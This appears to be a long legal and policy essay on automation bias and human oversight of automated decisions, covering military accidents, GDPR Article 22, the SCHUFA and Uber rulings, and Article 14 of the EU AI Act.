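| Decisions about individuals in Europe | Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the forerunner of GDPR Article 22, restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing | The rule did little to prevent errors or bias, whether human or automated |

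In the railway case, one employee in 428 died at work in 1894 and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied with the Act, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19, which means the death rate had risen by about 20 percent and the injury rate by about 74 percent. But these figures cover every kind of railway accident, so they are not evidence that coupling cars became more dangerous. Trains may also have become busier, or companies may have reported more of their accidents. Jones notes that Congress passed a law in 1910 to get better evidence on whether safety measures worked.

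She reports that after 1910, Congress required standards for equipment and inspection, and the railways started safety programmes. Deaths and injuries fell by 75 percent between 1920 and 1940. If the later measures caused the fall, the mistake in 1893 was to require a device and nothing else, which is a much milder criticism than saying the device backfired.

The case on searches involves no human reviewer, but it shows how institutions respond to a legal distinction. The US National Security Agency counted data as "collected" only once an employee had received it in intelligible form. Jones argues that rules like this encouraged automated surveillance that kept people away from the data. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions gives institutions a reason to do the opposite and add a person who does very little. Jones concedes that American courts have not settled the point. In 1976,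 for example, an appeals court held that a tape recorder intercepts a call when it records it, even if nobody listens.

The camera and robocall cases are weaker. Rear-end collisions are usually less serious than side-on ones, so an increase in them does not show that a junction has become more dangerous overall. Jones thinks the problem with robocalls is that people don't want them, not that a machine makes them. That is reasonable, but people dial more slowly than machines, so a rule that makes callers dial by hand may prevent a great many calls. She does not estimate how many unwanted calls people would have received without the restrictions.

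Only the European case concerns a human-oversight clause, and no evidence supports it. Jones says that Article 15 "has done little" against bias and error, but for this claim she cites only the directive itself and drafts of the law that became the GDPR. She offers no court decisions, complaints or comparison with countries that had no such rule. She may well be right, since the directive was 20 years old by then and exceptions had weakened it considerably, but her article can't be cited as proof that oversight clauses fail.

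She makes one argument about Article 15 that does not concern automation bias. She warns that if some people can ask for a human decision while everyone else goes through the automated system, the exception may favour those who have always been treated favourably. The danger here is that reviewers will depart from the machine's output too readily, for the wrong people. Both problems could arise under one clause if reviewers approve most cases without reading them but make exceptions for applicants who know how to complain.

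Jones acknowledges that her cases may not reflect a general trend. They suggest that a rule about whether a person is present can fail to address what lawmakers care about, but they do not show that adding a reviewer usually leaves people worse off.

### Fair automation principles

Engineers had long treated the human role as a matter of degree, and Jones wanted lawmakers to do the same. She describes a ten-step scale from the 1970s that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without any human involvement. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to these two steps. Later researchers applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this approach,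 a welfare agency could automate record collection almost completely but leave the choice to a caseworker.

The right level of automation depends on the task. Jones accepts full automation where nobody could react in time, as when control rods drop into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. An anaesthetist works with less automation, so that she stays familiar with how the system is working in case she has to take over.

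As a remedy, Jones proposes seven "fair automation practices principles". They cover risk assessment, transparency, the detection and correction of errors, discrimination testing, sensitive situations, predictability, and the effects of moving a task between person and machine. The error principle is the most relevant to oversight clauses. Under it, failures should not be "surprising, silent, or irresolvable", and Jones adds that a system that relies on people to catch errors must give them the tools to do so. The USS Gettysburg would not have met that standard in 2024, because its IFF equipment stopped working without the sailors on watch knowing.

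The principles are too vague to enforce as they stand. Jones deliberately wrote them as questions for designers, users, lawyers and others to work out together, so a court could not easily tell whether a company had complied. She modeled them on 1970s principles on personal data, which legislators later turned into detailed privacy laws. She objects to clauses that simply require a person, but not to a law that says what that person must be able to do.

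### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with what happens to the operator after a failure. In a 2019 paper, she described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

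Her best-known source cases are civilian. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light showed that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close, but not that the valve was still open. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. In both accidents the operators made serious mistakes, but the equipment had put them in a confusing situation at a critical moment.

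Green uses the idea to argue that oversight clauses let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to junior staff who did not design the system or choose to use it. His main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match by facial recognition software. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief did too, calling it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", even though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

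With an error rate like that, the decision to use the software deserves at least as much scrutiny as the detective's work. But the detective still had a duty to investigate, and a law that excused him completely would remove one of the few reasons to check a match. Green also does not compare Detroit with a police force that had no policy on human review. The case shows that leaders can shift blame to their staff, but they might do the same without an oversight clause.

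This objection does not depend on automation bias, because a reviewer who distrusts the machine but has two minutes per file can become a scapegoat just as easily as one who trusts it. The objection supports the claim that oversight clauses do harm, whereas the evidence on bias mainly supports the claim that they do no good.

The military cases only partly fit Elish's idea. The inquiry into the Vincennes concentrated on the crew and paid almost no attention to the company that built Aegis, as she would predict. But the crew largely escaped punishment, as did the soldiers involved in the Patriot shootdowns. Captain Rogers also had much more control over what happened than the operators Elish describes. The collision of the USS John S. McCain fits better, because the blame fell much more on the ship's officers than on the developers of its steering system.

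### Through the weapons debate

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*. The ban would also cover weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the person made no practical difference. The campaigners wanted to keep people in control of weapons, so they treated nominal supervision as a reason to demand effective supervision, whereas critics of oversight clauses treat it as a reason not to require oversight.

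Many governments and campaigners then adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". Green notes that it has wide support, but there is no agreement on what it requires. He makes the same complaint about civilian policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, so his argument draws on the vagueness of the weapons debate but not on the military accidents.

Patriot suited this debate because it was a real weapon with an automatic mode and a record of killing people by mistake. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) contrasted the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and Kahn and colleagues did the same in 2024. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), cites a 2016 report by Scharre to show that more than 30 states have air and missile defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode. The passage does not discuss how crews perform.

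News and policy writers have used Patriot for several different purposes:

- Breaking Defense presents it as an example of "the illusion of human judgment", which arises when the person supervising a machine is complacent or inattentive.
- Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses it to introduce the errors that automation can bring into war. It relays the manufacturer's description of "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override".
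- ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both Patriot and Aegis to show that autonomous weapons are decades old. It says they can attack "without a human pulling the trigger on each shot".

Each use loses some accuracy. The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the track by IFF before firing, so it was neither complacent nor inattentive. Breaking Defense also refers to 11 Patriot "launches", two of which hit allied aircraft, but 11 was the number of engagements, not missiles. The manufacturer's phrase blurs the difference between a person who must approve each shot and one who can only stop it. ARI is right about what the weapons can do, but a reader could easily assume that the Tornado was lost this way, when the crew chose to fire.

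### Into general AI policy

The brief by Kahn and colleagues brought Patriot and Aegis into general AI policy. Subtitled *The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, it lists policing, immigration and welfare alongside the armed forces as areas where more sophisticated AI has made automation bias a bigger problem. The two weapons form the last of its three case studies, after Tesla's Autopilot and the cockpits of Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

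The brief's subtitle is more critical of human oversight than its text. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "a tractable issue", and they think well-adjusted human and technical safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing the risks of AI. An official who read only the subtitle might conclude that the brief recommends removing human oversight.

The accidents matter more to this brief than to Jones's article. Jones could have left out the Vincennes without changing any of her five case studies, but without Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues would lose their main evidence that an organisation can create automation bias through its training and procedures. Any mistakes in their account therefore matter more. They treat Patriot as a case of people following incorrect directions from a machine. That description fits the loss of the Tornado well enough, but it fits the loss of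 the Navy F/A-18 less well, since in Hawley's account the officer in charge never meant to fire.

Retellings of the Vincennes accident have drifted further. In Jones's account, the computer identified the airliner as an enemy, while in Kahn and colleagues' account, it identified the airliner as civilian. The two accounts use the same accident to make different points about trust in machines, which should worry anyone who wants to use it as evidence for a general law of human behaviour.

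Writers now also use civilian cases to warn about military AI. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading*, a March 2026 opinion article in Military Times, uses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Some operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, until the step meant nothing to them. One restarted the machine several times in a row and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

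The Therac-25 is a better comparison than Patriot for much civilian review. A benefits officer who clicks through hundreds of routine approvals is in a similar position to the Therac-25 operator, and neither has to respond to an incoming missile. The operators had learned to ignore the machine's messages because most of them were meaningless. A designer can change that, so the case doesn't show that confirmation steps are useless.

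### Critics who do not need the accidents

Green relies on laboratory experiments, reviews of research on automation bias, and studies of how judges, police officers and other officials use algorithms. His argument would be no weaker if Jones had misdescribed the Vincennes incident. To answer Green, defenders of oversight clauses need evidence about civilian reviewers.

His sources still draw partly on aviation and defence. He cites Jones, but only for the general point that systems combining people and machines are hard to design and regulate. He also cites Bainbridge, Elish, and work by Cummings, whose research included missile planning. Much of the early research on automation bias studied flying. Jones, for example, takes the term from a 1998 paper about decisions in highly automated cockpits. Writers who apply the concept to a welfare office may therefore bring in assumptions from the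 cockpit, such as an operator who must watch for rare failures.

Crootof and colleagues open with examples from hospitals, policing and benefits as well as weapons. They criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. The name comes from a list that psychologists drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is close to Jones's irony, but Crootof and colleagues disagree with her about railways, the source of her most dramatic case. They count railways, along with nuclear reactors and medical devices, as successes in regulating people and machines together.

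Civilian evidence can also change when later papers cite it. Crootof and colleagues, citing Green, write that more than 40 government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green's survey covered 41 documents from around the world, including manuals and court rulings, and only about a third were American.

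## Can a token human reviewer satisfy GDPR Article 22?

European regulators say that if a person merely signs off what the software has decided, the decision still counts as automated and Article 22 still applies. An appeal court in Amsterdam took the same view in 2023. But the article does not say how much the person has to do. An applicant whose bank refuses her a loan usually cannot tell whether an employee read her file or just clicked a button, so an organisation may benefit from a token reviewer until someone checks.

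### What Article 22 says

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading judgment on it is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

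The court said Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. Stopping someone's welfare payments has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions the article covers.

Although the article is worded as a "right", the court read it as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. The exceptions are fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

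Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same protections. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Organisations must also tell people about the automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble also mentions an explanation of the individual decision, but Article 22(3) does not.

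### Before the decision or after it

A person can enter this process at two points, and the legal consequences are very different.

| | A loan officer who takes part in the decision | An employee who reviews an automated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| When they act | Before the applicant gets an answer | After the applicant objects |
| Effect under Article 22 | Real involvement takes the decision outside the article | The article still applies, and the review is one of its safeguards |
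| What they have to work with | The score and whatever else is in the file | The same, plus the applicant's own account |
| If their review is nominal | The applicant may never learn that she had a right to object | The applicant objects and gets the machine's answer again |

An organisation that puts a loan officer into the process no longer has to offer the later human review under Article 22. That is reasonable if the officer really decides, because a person has already considered the case. But if the officer accepts the system's output without considering the case, the applicant gets no human judgement and appears to have no right to ask for any.

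Automation bias could affect both the reviewer and the employee who handles objections, since each can see what the computer concluded. But unlike the Patriot crew that interrogated the Tornado, the employee who handles objections can learn something new, because an applicant can say that the unpaid debt on her record belongs to somebody else.

Critics sometimes confuse human review before a decision with human intervention after it. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, cites the right to obtain human intervention, then argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections just by setting up human review departments. A department that only handles complaints about automated refusals does not exempt a company from Article 22, because complaint handling is part of what the article requires. The loophole exists only if the department acts before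 the decision is made.

Clyde makes a stronger argument about the reviewers themselves. He describes social media moderators who are under pressure to work faster, must follow strict instructions, and see only the posts that the software selects. He goes too far in arguing that a company with enough people to review every decision properly would have had no need to automate, because software can still save time by collecting documents or settling the easy cases. But a company that automates to cut staff costs has a strong reason to limit the time its reviewers spend.

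### The incentive to add a reviewer

The word "solely" makes even a perfunctory reviewer valuable to a lender. If the lender can claim that a person took part in a decision, it no longer needs one of the three exceptions, does not have to offer a review under Article 22(3), and escapes the special duty to explain the logic of its automated decisions. Nothing in the article's wording requires the reviewer to be good, so a perfunctory one may be enough, as Baum and Laux argue.

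Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, called nominal review of this kind "quasi-automation" in a 2019 paper. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because a lender may not need to tell its staff to agree with the score. It can give them a recommendation and very little time, and rely on most of them to agree.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) explains why the pretence of human review matters in itself. The paper distinguishes whether a person is in the loop from whether a person appears to be. It counts a person as "in the loop" if they have meaningful influence over particular cases, which might include the power to override the machine.

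| | A person is in the loop | No person is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be | Manifest humanity (an ordinary court hearing) | Skeuomorphic humanity (a chatbot that passes for a person) |
| No person appears to be | Faux automation (a "self-driving" robot that someone steers remotely) | Full automation (a lottery draw) |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as a camera app's shutter click. Like a chatbot that seems human, a refusal letter that carries the name of a loan officer who never considered the case gives a false appearance of human involvement. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch between appearance and reality confuses people about what they are dealing with and deprives them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. It also makes it hard for the public to debate whether machines should make such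 decisions, because voters do not know that machines are making them.

As their creators acknowledge, the four categories simplify how real offices work, because a person can have more or less influence on a decision. For example, an officer who overrules the score once a month is hard to classify.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human involvement in automated decisions. Under "trivial monitoring", a person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change its answer. In an "endpoint action", the machine does its part and then a person decides the outcome. In an "involved interaction", the work passes between person and machine as often as necessary, as when a loan officer can ask for new payslips and have the score recalculated. Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 22 does not account for these differences.

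They favour the most involved arrangement because it gives people more chances to notice a problem. Their mathematical argument shows that a person with more points of influence can do more, but not that she will make better decisions. They also cite research suggesting that human involvement increases people's use of AI but may reduce accuracy. A lawmaker who wants fewer wrongful refusals would need evidence that the extra involvement helps.

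A lender can also avoid scrutiny by automating only part of the process. In a 2021 article, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined decisions made in several stages. Suppose software rejects the weakest third of job applicants and a manager interviews the rest. The employer can truthfully say that a manager makes its hiring decisions, but the rejections of the weakest third were fully automated. Whether Article 22 applies may depend on which stage a court treats as the decision.

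### The regulators' answer

A token reviewer does not satisfy Article 22, according to guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in February 2018, before the GDPR took effect. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", in the passage that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the machine's output "without any actual influence on the result", the guidelines still treat the decision as solely automated.

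This guidance largely answers the claim that the law requires only that a person be present, but courts do not have to follow it. It is also vague about difficult cases. For example, an experienced officer may have full authority and competence but only 90 seconds for each file. If she changes one decision in a thousand, she has influenced the results, but only in that one case.

Inspectors cannot rely on the agreement rate alone to catch nominal review. Suppose a score leads to the wrong answer for 5 applicants in 100. An officer who catches all five mistakes will still agree with the score 95 times. One who catches three will agree 97 times, which looks much like the 100 times of an officer who reads nothing. In lending, mistakes are especially hard to count because a bank rarely finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid. Inspectors therefore also need to know how long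 officers spend on each file, what they can see, and what happens to them if they disagree with the score.

Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and maintained that its employees had been involved in the decisions. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In a related case decided the same day, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain automated processes that affected its drivers' work and pay.

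The Uber ruling is the most direct answer to the critics, because the company had reviewers and still lost. Uber had to produce the evidence, which matters because drivers could hardly have proved what happened in an office they had never seen. But the drivers had to go to court, with the support of an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and few people who are refused a loan or a job interview will sue. A ruling by one national court also does not bind courts in other EU countries.

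### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the company had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

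If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would not have to explain the score's logic to her, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 in this way. On 7 December 2023 it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan.

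The SCHUFA ruling makes a token reviewer at the bank much less useful for avoiding Article 22. Even if the bank's employee counts as involved, nobody at SCHUFA, the credit agency, took part in calculating the score, so the score is itself a solely automated decision if it largely determines the outcome. The agency then needs its own exception to Article 22. It usually has no contract with the person it scores, so it would probably have to rely on national law or explicit consent.

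Under the judgment, the more reviewers defer to a score, the stronger the case for applying Article 22. The court did not ask why banks follow the scores. A bank employee might defer to the machine or have no time to disagree, or the bank might have a policy of refusing anyone below a cut-off. In each case the score plays the determining role, so Article 22 applies to it. Critics who use automation bias to argue that Article 22 is useless need to address this reasoning.

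The ruling leaves several questions open, though. The court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, for example whether it would be enough that a low score leads to refusal in 70 percent of cases. It also did not define meaningful human involvement, because nobody disputed that the score was automated. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank calculates the score itself. The concern about circumvention remains, but the gap in OQ's access to information would not arise, since the bank knows how its own model works.

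The judgment left open whether credit scoring is lawful in Germany. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law authorises such scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

### One loan application

Suppose Maria applies online for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency gives her a low score because it has wrongly attached another person's unpaid debt to her record.

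If the bank's computer rejects Maria automatically, Article 22 plainly applies. The bank must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, that a law authorises it, or that she explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can ask for a person to look at her case. She can then explain that the debt isn't hers.

Now suppose a loan officer has the score, Maria's bank statements and the power to approve the loan. He notices that the debt is registered at an address where she has never lived, calls her, and approves the application. If he had refused it after the same checks, Article 22 would not have covered the refusal, so it would not have given her a right to a second opinion. She could still use the rest of the GDPR to see her data and have the mistake corrected. If the bank's officers often approve people with low scores, the agency's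 score probably isn't a decision under the SCHUFA ruling either.

In the third version, the officer handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day, which gives him 96 seconds for each. His screen shows the score and a red or green light, but no bank statements. He clicks "refuse", and Maria gets a letter with his name on it. Under the 2018 guidelines, this is still a solely automated decision. The bank has broken the law unless an exception applies and it has offered her the safeguards. The agency's score is probably a decision too, since the bank follows it almost every time.

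Maria has the same rights in the third version as in the first, but she is much less likely to use them because the letter suggests that a person has already considered her case. If she does complain, the bank must be able to show that it complied with the GDPR, and it will struggle to do so if it can only produce a log of 96-second approvals and refusals.

She might well be better off with the openly automated bank. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and staff spend one minute on each, about 167 hours in total. If the computer made every decision and 300 people contested theirs, the same hours would allow more than half an hour per objection. But this wouldn't help people who don't realise the score is wrong or don't know how to object. It would also favour confident complainers, a problem Jones warned about with the European rule that preceded Article 22.

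### The law at the end of 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the EU has not adopted any. The draft would allow solely automated decisions "only where" one of the exceptions applies. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

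EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That difference may be small, since a rule that allows something only in three cases forbids it in all others. The change to the contract exception matters more. A bank could no longer lose a case simply because its loan officers could have made the decision, and EDRi warned that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

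It might also give banks less reason to fake a human decision, because they could lawfully automate it. But they would still have to offer human review to anyone who objected, so some might prefer to keep the token officer.

The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary published in November, lists the Council's GDPR changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests and breach reporting, among others, but none to Article 22. This is consistent with the March report, though the summary may omit changes that are in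 the full text.

The position is not yet law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* noted that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations on the final text could begin. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a site that tracks them. The separate part of the package that amends the AI Act was adopted much faster, on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

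The United Kingdom has gone further by ruling out the token reviewer in the statute itself. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

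The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already set out its view in guidance on AI. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. According to the guidance, automation bias is one reason a system intended only to support human decisions may count as solely automated.

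The Act also makes automation easier. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions by computer alone, unless sensitive data is involved. It must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British lender therefore gains less from a token reviewer than a German lender does, but it could still use one to avoid telling applicants that they can object.

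## Does AI Act Article 14 ignore automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no other provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. Critics have better grounds for arguing that the article does too little about the bias. It obliges providers to help people stay aware of it, but people can know about a bias and still act on it. The article also sets no minimum for how many of an AI system's mistakes an overseer should catch.

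Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and systems that act as safety components in regulated products. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### The provider's design duty

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider could therefore break the law by supplying a confusing display, even if no reviewer has yet made a mistake because of it. Under this paragraph, a regulator could question a design like the Aegis screens,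 which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A reviewer who approves everything unread is arguably misusing the system, and after four decades of research on automation bias, a provider could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable.

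The third paragraph of Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of a credit score might design a screen that shows a loan officer the applicant's bank statements before the score. It might also tell the bank how many files an officer can properly review in a day.

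### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the law.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country |
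| (b) Remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output | She practises on files with deliberately wrong scores |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 40 means a 40 percent risk of default |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve an applicant with a low score |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can suspend automatic refusals without losing the applications |

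Providers have to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is sensible, since a stop button matters more on a surgical robot than on software that ranks job applications. But the phrase also lets a provider argue that an expensive safeguard was disproportionate.

The first ability may be the hardest to provide. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The tool's provider must comply with the Act but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Without that information, the provider cannot fully explain the tool's limitations to an employer, and the employer's recruiters will struggle to oversee the tool however alert they are.

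### What changed after the 2021 draft

Crootof, Kaminski and Price used the Commission's April 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate a human in the loop. The draft already named automation bias, so that passage was not a response to their criticism, but the legislators did change several other things.

The draft Act required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which nobody can do with a large machine-learning model. The final Act requires them to "properly understand the relevant" capacities and limitations. The draft also left the deployer, which it called the user, largely free to decide how to organise oversight. It mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority only in the preamble, whereas Article 26(2) of the final Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have them.

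These changes make the article more realistic and put some of the burden on the organisation that employs the overseer, but they do not define the overseer's job. A bank could have an officer approve every loan, check a sample or just watch for unusual patterns, and Article 14 does not specify which is enough for which kind of decision.

### Does awareness help?

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Article 14 "neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses" the causes of automation bias, including people's limited attention and the trust they develop in accurate systems. Article 14 does acknowledge the bias itself, but the essay is right that it mentions neither of these causes, and warning overseers about the bias does not give them more attention to spare.

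*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that point (b) anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with an AI's help. This shows that trained professionals are susceptible, but testing point (b) would require comparing clinicians who had help staying aware of the bias with clinicians who did not. The share of errors also does not show whether the AI did more harm than good.

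Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read point (b) as requiring them only to tell overseers that the bias exists. They think this reading is wrong because the first paragraph requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, so a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not done enough. Their argument is persuasive, since a printed warning might satisfy point (b) taken alone but could hardly satisfy the whole article. No court has yet ruled on it.

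Laux and Ruschemeier also describe what providers could do beyond giving a warning, drawing on American efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courtrooms. Designers can add prompts to the work screen, slow the pace of decisions, simplify each task and record decisions so that patterns show up. They caution that automation bias is mostly a problem of attention rather than prejudice, so measures against one may not work against the other. Slowing the pace seems the most likely to work against automation bias too, because the Patriot crew that took time to examine the flight data held its fire.

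Measures against automation bias can go too far. It is the only bias the Act names, so a provider that wants to look compliant has a reason to make overseers distrust the system. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An overseer corrects 40 of those errors but also overturns 60 correct decisions. She has caught 80 percent of the system's errors, yet the number of wrong decisions has risen from 50 to 70. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this risk because they minded human errors less than errors that shift power to a machine. Applicants might not share that preference if an overseer wrongly overturns their approval.

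The same example shows a problem with the objection that Article 14 sets no threshold of effectiveness. The overseer would satisfy a rule requiring her to catch 80 percent of errors, even though she makes things worse. A single figure would also make little sense for both X-rays and job applications. A better rule might require each provider to measure how the person and the system perform together, compare this with the system alone, and publish both results. Article 14 does not clearly require that, so the objection is partly right.

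### Two people to confirm a match

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This safeguard does not depend on awareness of automation bias.

The word "separately", which was not in the 2021 draft, matters a great deal. Suppose each checker would accept one false match in five. If they work independently, both will accept the same false match one time in 25. If the second checker sees the first's verdict and follows it, the rate stays at one in five. In practice the benefit of separate checks will be smaller, because two checkers looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, much as the same interference may have misled both Patriot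 batteries before the loss of the Navy F/A-18.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception covers the authorities whose false matches can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A police force like Detroit's could be exempt if it were in a member state whose law considered the rule disproportionate.

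### Article 26 and the deployer

Any automation bias would arise where the deployer uses the system, but Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this allocation to the Act's origins in product safety law. Even specialists sometimes misattribute the duty. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, assigns it to deployers.

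Research has linked automation bias to many factors, including tiredness, workload, training, screen design, and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. A bank could therefore use an excellent system but give its officers 90 seconds per file, and they would still approve nearly everything.

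Article 26(2) fills some of this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address the bias as far as they control its causes. The legislators thought the bias important enough to name in Article 14, so it would be odd if deployers could leave it out of their overseers' training.

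Articles 14 and 26 clearly deal with two causes of nominal review, a lack of information and a lack of skill. Neither article mentions time, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "necessary support". Incentives are harder to fit under either article. A bank that pays its officers by the file, or reprimands them whenever an applicant they approved against the score fails to repay, could claim that they have training, authority and support, even though they would still have good reason to agree with the score.

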